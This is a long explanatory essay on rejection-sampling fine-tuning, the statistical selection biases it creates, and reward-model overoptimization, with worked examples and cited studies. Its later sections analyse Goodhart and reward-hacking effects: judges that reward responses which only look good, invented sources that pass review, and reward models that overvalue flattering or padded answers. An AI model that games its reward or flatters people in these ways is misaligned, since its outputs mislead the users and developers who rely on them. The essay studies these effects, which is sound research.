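Accept-until-good puts heavy weight on hard prompts because it takes more draws where the model fails more often. A session with an acceptance rate of 0.01 takes 100 draws on average, so the push per draw is the same as under the fixed rule.

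Whether that is a good use of draws is an open question. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the acceptance rate. A sufficiently flexible model would maximize either by always giving acceptable responses, and they expect the best choice to depend on the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides evidence for weighting hard prompts more heavily. In a maze-solving experiment with a small model, its method with 16 draws per maze did better than GRPO with 128. The method also matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks when used to train two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 draws each. The practical version of the method also subtracts an average over all responses, including failures, so the results support the weighting but don't show that a developer can safely discard failures.

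### The procedure and its history

In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) divides rejection-sampling fine-tuning into five steps. The developer takes a prompt, samples several responses with enough randomness to make them differ, ranks them, keeps the best one or few, and fine-tunes the model on those as if people had written them. Patel notes that people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write a good one.

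The early versions differ mainly in how many responses they draw and which model they train. STaR, from 2022, taught models to reason by training them on their own explanations, keeping only those that led to the correct answer. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes STaR as generating one response per problem, always choosing the most probable token, and starting each round of training from the original model. For difficult problems, STaR put the answer in the prompt and asked for an explanation. Those explanations are not samples from the model's distribution for the original prompt, so the truncation formula doesn't cover them.

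RFT (2023) sampled many responses per problem. *SELF-EXPLORE* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a version of it that first fine-tunes a model on human solutions and then samples 100 solutions to each training question. It removes duplicates, so a solution the model generates forty times counts no more than one it generates once. It then keeps the solutions whose final answer is correct and trains the original pre-trained model on them. The resulting data is more varied than the truncated distribution and, by the argument above, further from the model's own distribution.

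RAFT, also from 2023, repeats the process in rounds. In each round, the current model generates several responses per prompt, the judge keeps those with the highest reward, and training continues from the current model. Llama 2, a major chat model released the same year, also used the method. Russo cites it as an example of fine-tuning on high-reward responses in language-model alignment, where the judge is usually a reward model rather than an answer key.

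*BRiTE* (2025) classes these methods as forms of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure for fitting models with hidden variables. It alternates between inferring the hidden variable under the current model and refitting the model to the result. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the hidden variable is the reasoning that leads to that answer, and one way to infer it is to resample until the answer is correct.

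### Current use

Rejection sampling is still standard. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it a chapter among the main optimization methods, alongside reinforcement learning. Most recent reports from developers describe combining the two, with automatic checks rather than labelers judging the outputs.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model for physical-world agents that was trained with rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning. After the first stage, the developers draw four reasoning traces per query and keep those whose answers pass the check used for the reward. They then train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on these traces and start the second stage from that copy. They credit this approach to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. They describe reinforcement learning as an expensive way to scale up reasoning,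 and use rejection sampling to turn the skills from the first stage into a large dataset.

Acceptance rules can require much more than correctness. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on agents that write weather reports, requires a correct answer, at least one call to the right tool and validly formatted output. Of the runs by its four-billion-parameter model, 31.7% earned full credit and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The paper keeps at most two runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The cap stops easy questions from filling the dataset. Unlike truncation, the preferences change the relative odds among runs that pass.

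*WEFT* (2026) comes closest to resampling until an output looks good. It trains agents on sequences of tasks, each with its own automatic check. When a task fails, the software restores the state from before that task and resamples only that part, up to a fixed number of retries. If each of three tasks succeeds half the time, restarting from the beginning would take eight full runs on average, while this method takes about two tries per task. It also slightly changes the distribution of accepted runs, because restarting from the beginning favors early steps that make later success likely, and resampling one task at a time doesn't, as long as the later tasks pass before the retries run out.

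In both WEFT and *Marathoner* (2026), a separate teacher model generates the data. *Marathoner* ran Kimi K3 on coding-agent tasks, kept only the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test, and used them to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. The closest-distribution argument here applies to the teacher, so the accepted runs may be very unlike anything the student would write. The gradient derivation does not apply because the student did not produce the samples.

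### Comparisons with methods that use failures

An obvious objection to training only on accepted responses is that it wastes information. In the session about the sky, the labeler read and rejected three responses, and fine-tuning uses none of them. Xiong and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost this way. They trained two models on mathematics problems from a set of about 860,000, using an automatic checker to judge the responses. For RAFT and GRPO, they used 1,024 prompts per round and four responses per prompt. They tuned each algorithm's settings separately and measured accuracy on three benchmarks, averaging over 16 responses per problem.

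RAFT and RAFT++ are two of the accepted-only entries in the table. RAFT++ corrects for changes in the model while it trains on a batch. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and limits the effect of extreme ratios. PPO is an older reinforcement-learning method that trains an additional network to predict reward. Iterative DPO repeatedly builds preference pairs from the model's own correct and incorrect responses.

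| Method | Trains on failures | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Only from prompts with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the larger model and 0.8 points on the smaller one. I would not rank the methods by such small gaps. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in the randomness of the model's output, which left it exploring fewer solutions, and they conclude that failures help keep exploration going.

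Their other experiments show that failures can also do harm. Removing prompts on which all responses were wrong improved REINFORCE more than any other single change they tried. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added little. They therefore credit most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to its ignoring prompts on which every response gets the same reward.

The gradient derivation helps explain why the gaps are small. The probabilities of passing and failing sum to one, so lowering the total probability of failing raises the probability of passing by the same amount. On average, then, failures add no new direction to the first step, though they can make the estimate of that direction less noisy and change how much weight each prompt gets.

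A failed response can still contain information that a single verdict on the whole response leaves out. Hwang and colleagues tested this with three seven-billion-parameter models on two sets of math problems. On the harder set, MATH, ordinary DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions did worse than the best RFT checkpoint for two of the three models. For one of these two, DeepSeek-Math, DPO raised an RFT checkpoint's score only from 34.82% to 34.92%.

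The researchers then looked for the first wrong step in each failed solution. They sampled four continuations from each step and marked the first step from which none reached the correct answer. Training the model to avoid that step, while leaving the earlier ones alone, raised the same checkpoint's score to 37.68%. So the failures were useful once the researchers had located the error. A labeler who presses "regenerate" records only an overall verdict, and training on that kind of information added 0.1 points.

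Failed solutions may even be worth imitating. *Shape of Thought* (2025) points out that reasoning with a wrong final answer often contains many correct steps. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on all of its roughly 1,000 reasoning traces with training on the 421 that reached the correct answer, and concluded that the incorrect traces helped. Filtering had removed many long attempts at difficult problems, which reduced the standard deviation of trace length from about 36,300 tokens to about 8,300. But the full set was also more than twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including failures. Failed short chat responses are probably less useful, because they have fewer separate steps to learn from.

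Supporters of accepted-only training reply that it is simpler because it needs no preference pairs, reward model or record of rejected responses. It is also more stable, because the logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. Training that lowers the probability of a rejected response can therefore continue indefinitely, and the freed probability may not go to anything better. Xiong and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why REINFORCE scored 3.4 points below RAFT++ on the Llama model.

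Russo gives a theoretical version of the reply. Imitating successes exactly can't lower the success rate, and when the method fails, it barely changes the model. In his example, a system picks equally often between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes raises the overall rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The guarantee covers exact imitation in a single round. Over repeated rounds, a model may stop producing some acceptable responses, and training only on accepted responses can't recover them.

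### What the argument assumes about the judge

All of these guarantees concern the rate at which the judge accepts responses. They carry over to quality only if acceptance tracks quality. To make that precise, let a(y) be the probability that the judge accepts response y, and q(y) its true quality. Accepted responses occur in proportion to π(y)a(y), so a short calculation gives

mean quality of accepted responses = mean quality of all responses + Cov(a, q)/w,

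where Cov(a, q) is the covariance between acceptance and quality over the model's responses. Selection improves the data on average if that covariance is positive and makes them worse if it is negative.

In the running example, the labeler judges quality perfectly and the gain is 1.75. If the labeler instead accepts the top tenth of responses by an impression that follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the gain falls to about 0.88. At a correlation of zero, there is no gain. The dataset's selection statistics (acceptance rate, divergence and number of draws) are the same in all three cases.

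Demanding more of each response doesn't necessarily help either. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options, one of which reliably scores about 0.9 while the others average 0.5 but vary widely. Raising the threshold for success at first favors the reliable option. But raising it too far favors the volatile options, because they are more likely to produce an extreme result, and average performance falls.

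The mathematics experiments nearly meet the assumption, since a checker can compare a final number with the known answer. But this check tests the answer more than the reasoning. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026), another model audited 195 derivations that reached the correct number and found that the premises supported only 12 of them.

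## The case that selected data misrepresent the model

The statisticians' objection applies even when the judge makes no mistakes. Anyone who treats accepted responses as typical of the model draws conclusions about the wrong population. In the running example, the model wrote every response in the dataset, but they are only the best tenth of its output. Their mean quality is 1.75, while the mean for all the model's responses is 0.

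*Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of William Greene's econometrics textbook, discusses a 1987 New York Post report that the typical "upper affluent American" made $142,000 a year. The figure came from a survey of households with incomes of at least $100,000, which the article said were only 2% of American households. Assuming that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, the chapter combines the two figures to estimate a mean income of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. The average for the selected households was more than five times the national average, and a reader could estimate the national average from the article only because it included the 2% figure. The equivalent number for a labeling dataset is the acceptance rate, which a file of accepted responses doesn't contain.

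### Truncation, censoring and incidental selection

A truncated sample entirely omits cases outside some range. A censored sample includes those cases but records only the range their values fall in, as when a bathroom scale shows "over 150 kg". The kind of sample a labeling project produces depends on what its software stores.

| Stored for each prompt | What an analyst knows about the rejected responses | Kind of sample |
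|---|---|---|
| Accepted response only | Nothing, not even how many there were | Truncated |
| Accepted response and number of draws | How many there were, and that each fell below the threshold | Censored |
| Accepted response and all rejected texts | The same, plus features such as length | Censored, with known features |
| Last pair shown | One rejected text, but not how many came before it | Truncated, apart from one censored case |

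Discarding the censored observations turns a censored sample into a truncated one, as Greene (2005) describes in *Censored Data and Truncated Distributions*. A developer does the same by deleting the rejected responses before publishing a dataset. Analysts then can't estimate the probability of inclusion, which they could have done from the censored sample.

Outside researchers often cannot tell how responses got into a dataset. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically consist of preference pairs and often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached the raters. The pairs themselves do not show whether the labeler resampled before producing them.

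In the running example, selection acts directly on quality, the variable under study. Under incidental selection, inclusion depends on a different variable that is related to the one under study and often goes unrecorded. Suppose labelers accept responses on overall impression and store only the verdict, and a researcher later checks the accepted responses for factual accuracy. Some inaccurate responses get through because there is no accuracy cutoff, but the sample is still skewed if accurate responses tend to make a better impression. Incidental selection can occur in both truncated and censored records, because it concerns why a response is rejected, not what the software keeps afterwards.

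### The inverse Mills ratio

For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the values above a threshold is

μ + σλ, where λ = φ(α) / (1 − Φ(α)).

Here α is the threshold's distance above the mean in standard deviations, φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(α) is the share of the curve above it. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. In the running example, the height at 1.28 is 0.175 and the share above it is 0.1, so λ is 1.75. Since μ is 0 and σ is 1, the mean quality of the accepted responses is also 1.75. The whole apparent gain in quality comes from selection, and a much worse model with the same spread would show the same gain if the labeler accepted only its top tenth.

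This makes accepted responses a poor measure of a model's progress. Suppose a new version has a mean quality of 0.5 and the same spread as before, and the labeler still accepts anything above 1.28. The acceptance rate rises from 10% to 22%, and the average session shortens from ten draws to 4.6. But the mean quality of the accepted responses rises only from 1.75 to 1.85. They miss about four fifths of the improvement because the labeler compensated for the old model's weakness by drawing more often.

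### How a regression goes wrong

Selection also distorts relationships between variables. Suppose length and quality both follow bell curves across a model's fresh responses, with a correlation of 0.5. A regression of quality on length then has a standardized slope of 0.5, so a response one standard deviation longer is on average half a standard deviation better. The table shows what happens when the labeler accepts only responses whose quality is more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

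| | One standard deviation shorter than average | One standard deviation longer than average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality of fresh responses | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share accepted | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| Mean quality of accepted responses | 1.60 | 1.75 |

Long responses are better than short ones by one point among fresh responses, but by only 0.15 among accepted ones. A short response has to be exceptional for its length to pass, so accepted short responses exceed their expected quality by 2.10, while accepted long ones exceed theirs by 1.25. A regression on all the accepted responses gives length a slope of 0.11. An analyst with only those responses would conclude that length hardly matters, although the long responses in the table pass nine times as often as the short ones.

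*Limited Dependent Variables* proves that for normally distributed errors, the slope within the selected group is the true slope multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor varies from point to point, so no single straight line fits the selected data exactly. Greene notes that there are few general theoretical results on the size or direction of the error in an ordinary regression, but that in practice the estimates are usually too close to zero.

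Researchers who have the rejected responses can avoid this problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. That comparison would have been impossible if the rejected responses had been deleted.

### Selection as an omitted variable

James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) gives the general account of this problem. It treats selection bias as the familiar mistake of leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. For example, if older workers have less schooling but earn more, a regression of wages on schooling that omits age will give too low an estimate for schooling.

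The model has two equations. Applied to labeling, the first describes the quality q of a response with some feature x, such as its length:

q = βx + u.

The second describes the labeler, who accepts the response if

γx + v > c.

Here β is the true effect of the feature on quality, γ is its effect on the labeler's impression, and c is the labeler's threshold. The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects quality and impression. Both average zero over the model's fresh responses, whatever the value of x, and v has a standard deviation of 1. If u and v follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, and u has standard deviation σ, the average quality of accepted responses with feature x is

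βx + ρσλ(c − γx).

The second term is the omitted variable in an ordinary regression of q on x. Because it changes with x, the estimated slope includes part of its effect. In the length example, the term falls from 2.10 for the short responses to 1.25 for the long ones, which flattens the slope.

The formula also implies that selection leaves the slope on x correct in two cases. If ρ is zero, the labeler's unexplained preferences are unrelated to quality, so the extra term vanishes and the accepted responses accurately show how quality depends on x. If γ is zero, the feature doesn't affect acceptance, so the extra term is the same for every response and only makes the average too high.

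Selection can even make an irrelevant feature look important. Surveys record wages only for people who have jobs. If having children affects whether a woman takes a job but not what she could earn, a regression on working women can still find that mothers earn less. The same could happen with formatting. Suppose numbered lists make a response more likely to pass but are unrelated to its accuracy. A response without a list then needs other merits, such as accuracy, to pass. Accepted responses with lists will therefore be less accurate on average than those without, and an analyst could wrongly infer that lists make the model less accurate.

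To correct for selection, Heckman estimates the missing term and adds it to the regression. Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems*, adapt this correction to search engines, whose logs contain clicks only on results that users had a chance to see.

### Berkson's effect

The formatting example is one case of a wider effect named after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. As *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* explains, someone with two diseases is more likely to enter a hospital than someone with one, so the share of people with both is higher among patients than in the population the hospital serves. A study of patients alone can therefore find links between diseases that are unrelated in that population.

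*Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a case from the late 1950s in which a well-known professor reported, from autopsy data, that people with arteriosclerosis were less likely to have cancer. The article's author and the physician Willem van der Linden showed with a simple numerical example that this pattern could arise even if the two diseases were unrelated among the living. Different risks of death were enough to produce it, because autopsy data include only people who have died.

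Suppose a labeler scores each response for accuracy and fluency, and the two scores are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The labeler adds the scores and accepts the top tenth of the totals, which are those above 1.81. A response of average accuracy then needs a fluency above 1.81, which only 3.5% of such responses have. A response with an accuracy of 2 needs a fluency above −0.19, which 57% have. Among accepted responses, the mean fluency is 2.21 for those of average accuracy and 0.68 for those with an accuracy of 2.

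The correlation follows from a change of variables. Let s = (a + f)/√2 and d = (a − f)/√2. These are also independent standard normal variables, and acceptance depends only on s. Selection therefore reduces the variance of s to 0.17, as in the running example, and leaves the variance of d at 1. Converting back gives

- variance of a, and of f: (0.17 + 1)/2 = 0.585
- covariance of a and f: (0.17 − 1)/2 = −0.415
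- correlation: −0.415/0.585 = −0.71.

So the accepted responses show a strong trade-off between accuracy and fluency, although the model's full output has none. The trade-off is weaker when the labeler is more lenient, but even accepting half of all responses produces a correlation of −0.47, compared with −0.82 when the labeler accepts one in a hundred.

Truncation produces the correlation even though, as shown earlier, it preserves the relative odds among passing responses. The correlation comes entirely from the missing responses, most of which score low on both traits or too low on one for the other to make up the difference.

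The effect depends on the labeler letting one trait compensate for another. If the labeler instead sets a separate minimum for each trait and rejects any response that misses either, accuracy and fluency remain independent among the accepted responses, because passing one test is unrelated to the margin on the other. Real labelers probably do some of both, but a checklist with separate pass marks should distort correlations less than a single overall rating.

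A language model can also learn such a correlation from its training text. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (2022) analyzes datasets in which gender and another variable both influence whether a text is included. This makes the two variables dependent within the dataset even if they are otherwise unrelated. Likewise, a model fine-tuned on accepted responses would show the correlation of −0.71 in its own output if it imitated them perfectly. Its users would have little reason to complain, since accuracy and fluency would each average 1.24 instead of 0. But a developer who mistook the correlation for a property of the original model might stop trying to improve fluency for fear of losing accuracy.

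### When only the best outcome is stored

Some datasets keep the best of several responses from different models. In *What Makes A Good Fisherman?*, Cherapanamjeri, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) study the corresponding statistical problem, which they introduce with a story adapted from a 1951 paper by the economist Andrew Roy. An analyst visits a village where everyone either hunts or fishes, and wants to use villagers' height and weight to predict what they would earn at each. Fitting one line to the hunters' earnings and another to the fishers' will usually give two wrong lines, even with a representative sample of villagers, because people choose the work that pays them better. The analyst never sees what someone bad at fishing would have earned from it, because that person hunts.

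In a labeling project, the villagers are prompts, the occupations are models and the earnings are the quality of the responses. Suppose model A has a mean quality of 0 on every prompt, while model B has a mean of 1 on easy prompts and −1 on hard ones. Individual responses vary around these means with a standard deviation of 1. For each prompt, annotators compare one response from each model and keep the better one. Model B supplies 76% of the winners on easy prompts and 24% on hard ones, and its winning responses have a mean quality of 1.29 on easy prompts and −0.08 on hard ones. B's true gap between easy and hard prompts is 2 points, but its gap in the dataset is 1.37, because B's responses to hard prompts are selected only when B does unusually well or A does unusually badly.

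Cherapanamjeri and colleagues point out that this is harder than ordinary truncation. When the threshold is fixed, an analyst knows which responses would be missing under any guess about the model. Here the cutoff for B is whatever A produced, so a wrong guess about A also gives a wrong cutoff for B.

They consider two versions. In the first, the dataset records which model won. Their algorithm recovers how each model's quality depends on the prompt's features, and the data and computing time it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It assumes that quality is a linear function of the features plus independent, normally distributed noise of known size. The analyst must also know the selection rule, and every model must have a reasonable chance of winning on every prompt in the data.

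In the second version, the dataset records the winning score but not which model produced it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues were the first to prove that unlimited data would be enough to recover the separate models. Their proof also assumes that the features follow independent bell curves and that the models differ enough from one another. Their general algorithm needed data and time that grew exponentially with the number of models, k.

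Later work eased these requirements in stages. Gaitonde and Mossel's *Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (2024) reduced the amount of data needed to a polynomial in k and allowed noise that is not normally distributed, but its search still took exponential time. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou's *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (2025) showed that a rough search is enough, because gradient descent can refine a close starting guess. Search time therefore no longer depends on the accuracy required, though it is still exponential in k. Their result assumes independent normal noise, limits on the size of the effects, and models that are sufficiently different.

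Zhou (2026), in *Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time*, eliminated the exponential search over candidate directions in feature space that earlier algorithms used. The new algorithm uses only cases with an extremely high winning score. In those cases, the features nearly always point in a direction that favors one model, so they form a separate cluster for each model. The algorithm finds some of these directions, fits an ordinary regression for each corresponding model on cases where that model almost always wins, subtracts the contribution of the models it has found, and repeats for the rest. The noise may be correlated between models, as long as the analyst knows the correlation and it is the same for every pair. The other assumptions remain, and the running time grows quickly as the models become more alike.

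That last condition, sufficient separation between the models, excludes the most common case in language-model training. Kalavasis and colleagues note that without it, recovering the individual models is impossible. In ordinary best-of-n sampling, all n responses come from one model, so there is no separation. An analyst who knows n doesn't need these algorithms in that case, because the winner's distribution has the simple form F(y)^n. The new results are more relevant to data that mix outputs from several models, as Pick-a-Pic does with image generators. Even there, real prompts don't follow bell curves, and most datasets record which response won but not a numerical score. For now the results are a proof of what is possible in principle, not a ready-made tool for preference data.

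### Who needs the original distribution

Defenders of selection can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs the original distribution, because the data are collected to replace the old model with a better one. This is largely right for fine-tuning on accepted responses, since the training target is the truncated distribution and the accepted responses are a fair sample of it. Similarly, according to the textbook *Limited Dependent Variables*, whether the relationship in the selected group or in the whole population matters "depends on the intended inferences of the study".

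The reply fails when someone uses the data to measure how good a model is. People who use a chatbot usually read its first response, which is a draw from the model's own distribution. Accepted responses overstate the quality of that first draw and hide most of the difference between a weak model and a stronger one. They don't describe the fine-tuned model either, because its distribution is somewhere between the original and the truncated one, and finding out where requires sampling from it.

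Selection distorts failure rates even more clearly. By the labeler's own standard, a file of accepted responses contains no failures, whether the model fails 1% of the time or 99%. For a specific defect, the error depends on how often the labeler notices it. Suppose that 5% of fresh responses cite an invented source, and that labelers accept 1% of those, compared with 10% of all responses. Only 0.5% of the accepted responses will contain an invented source, a tenth of the true rate. If labelers never check sources, and invented ones are no more or less common in responses that read well, the rate among accepted responses will be the correct 5%. An analyst can't tell from the dataset alone which of these situations applies.

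To learn what labelers value, an analyst also needs to know which responses they rejected. In the length example, accepted responses are on average 0.88 standard deviations longer than the model's usual output, which is strong evidence that this labeler tends to accept long responses. But if the file contains only accepted responses, the analyst has no baseline for their length and cannot tell whether the labeler favors long responses or the model writes only long ones.

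This also affects training, because developers use preference data to build reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines how patterns in preference data lead reward models to overvalue responses that are too agreeable, padded or vague. It isolates each feature experimentally and measures how far the models' preferences differ from people's. It concludes that standard training pipelines magnify subtle artifacts in the data.

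A reward model also has to score fresh responses once training begins, including many that a labeler would have rejected. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) criticizes tests in which researchers create the rejected response artificially, for instance by damaging the chosen one, because such pairs don't represent what a reward model encounters in use. It instead uses 16,038 human preference labels for natural responses and large sets of sampled answers that software can check for correctness. So even a developer who cares only about the next model needs some ordinary samples from the current one, including its mistakes.

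## The case that repeated tries reward responses that only look good

In the example of invented sources, when labelers never checked, 5% of the responses they accepted contained one, which is the model's usual rate. That assumed invented sources were no more common in responses that read well. But an invented source may make a response look better researched. Suppose labelers accept 20% of the responses that cite one, compared with 10% of all responses. Then 10% of accepted responses will contain an invented source, twice the model's rate, and the labelers will not notice that resampling has made the data worse.

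According to the overoptimization view of resampling, a judge selects on apparent quality, which mixes true quality with the judge's errors, so selection favors responses the judge overrates as well as those that are really better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Both sides can agree that some of the apparent gain is false, but they disagree about whether stronger selection only improves responses less than it seems to or eventually makes them worse.

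### The winner's curse

The highest bidder at an auction is often someone who overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it also affects the best-looking response in a batch. Write a response's apparent quality as

s = q + e,

where q is its true quality and e is the judge's error. In the running example, q follows a standard normal distribution and the labeler makes no errors. Now suppose that e follows a standard normal distribution too and is independent of q. Apparent quality then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2.

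The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected apparent quality of best-of-10 is 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Since q and e have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any total, so the expected true quality is only 1.09. If a labeler instead accepts the top tenth of responses by appearance, the expected apparent quality is 2.48 and the expected true quality is 1.24.

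Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general version. If q and e are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected true quality = s × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

If the judge's errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of the apparent gain is real, but if they have four times the variance, only 20% is.

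The algebra is the same as in the accuracy and fluency example, with error replacing fluency. Among accepted responses, true quality and error therefore have a correlation of −0.71, so the responses the judge overrates most tend to be the worst of those accepted. About one accepted response in twenty is worse than the model's average response.

Still, in this model harder selection always raises true quality, though the apparent scores overstate it. Selection can lower true quality only if the errors have a differently shaped distribution or depend on quality.

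### Why the shape of the error matters

Suppose half of a model's responses are correct, with a quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a quality of 0. A response with score s has an error of s − 1 if correct and s if wrong. The odds that it is correct are therefore the probability density of an error of s − 1 divided by the density of an error of s. The table gives these odds, to one, for three error distributions. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of its center, and the Cauchy distribution falls off much more slowly.

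| Error distribution | Score of 1.6 | Score of 3 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 3.0 | 12 | 13,360 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy, scale 1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, a response with a very high score is almost certainly correct. With Laplace errors, higher scores eventually stop adding evidence, and no amount of selection raises the share of correct responses above 73%. With Cauchy errors, an error of 10 is almost as likely as an error of 9, so a score of 10 is only slightly better evidence of correctness than a coin toss. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that these three outcomes occur whenever quality has a ceiling and the error is independent of quality. As selection becomes stricter, true quality approaches the ceiling, levels off below it or returns to the model's ordinary average, depending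 on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes an accept-until-good judge, who accepts any response that scores above a threshold. It assumes that the error in the score is independent of the response's true quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the mean true quality of accepted responses falls back to the model's average as the threshold rises without limit. If large errors become rare as quickly as they do under a bell curve, and quality has no ceiling, mean true quality rises without limit as the threshold does.

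If errors follow a bell curve, an extreme total of quality and error most likely comes from both being fairly high. If errors are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a single enormous error, and a response with an error that large passes regardless of its quality.

A similar decline can happen at ordinary thresholds. Suppose a judge is perfect except that one response in a hundred, regardless of quality, has an impressive feature that adds 5 points to its apparent quality. A calculation gives the following results for accept-until-good.

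| Threshold | Average draws | Accepted responses with the feature | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 9 | 9% | 1.59 |
| 2 | 31 | 31% | 1.65 |
| 3 | 90 | 88% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 118 | 99.6% | 0.30 |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 triples the work and removes most of the benefit, because at 3 excellent responses are rarer than responses with the feature. Mean quality recovers to 0.80 at a threshold of 5, because the feature's bonus is fixed and the judge starts to select the better responses among those that have it. Under heavy-tailed error, a larger bonus is always possible, so mean quality never recovers.

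Heavy tails also weaken KL divergence as a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a judge's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score while diverging arbitrarily little from the original model. It only has to produce responses with enormous scores slightly more often than the original does. A developer who penalizes divergence during training may therefore still end up with a model that scores well but is no better than the original.

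Errors that depend on quality can cause the same problem without heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge makes no error on responses more than one unit from the average, and makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet mean true quality falls to zero, the average for all responses, as the threshold rises, because the highest scores nearly all go to mediocre responses. Gui, Shao and colleagues prove that if the judge's errors vary most on the worst responses, strict enough selection produces results worse than picking at random.

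### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on overoptimization. Measuring it requires many preference labels, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a model in place of the human. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project on following instructions. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote n responses to each prompt, a proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that response.

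As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The gold score closely followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, a slightly different formula fitted, d(α − β log d), and both the rise and the fall took more divergence.

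The two constants roughly match the two problems described above. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the proxy's own score to the winner's curse, which reduces the gain without reversing it. They attribute β mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

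Larger proxies had a smaller β, and the decline was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size. More training data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped considerably, but training on the same data four times did not. The size of the model writing the responses mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

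One of their printed examples shows this selection effect. A proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top-scoring answer was "A sponge" among ten draws, a vague sentence about stirring liquid among thirty, and an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris among a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.15 to −0.34. Among 30,000 draws, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge answer's.

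As that last score shows, the "human" in this experiment was itself a model with odd preferences. The experiment measures how far a small model's judgment departs from a larger model's under strong selection, not how far a labeler's judgment departs from the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. When labelers resample in person, there is no proxy model to exploit, only their own blind spots, and the values of α and β for those are unknown.

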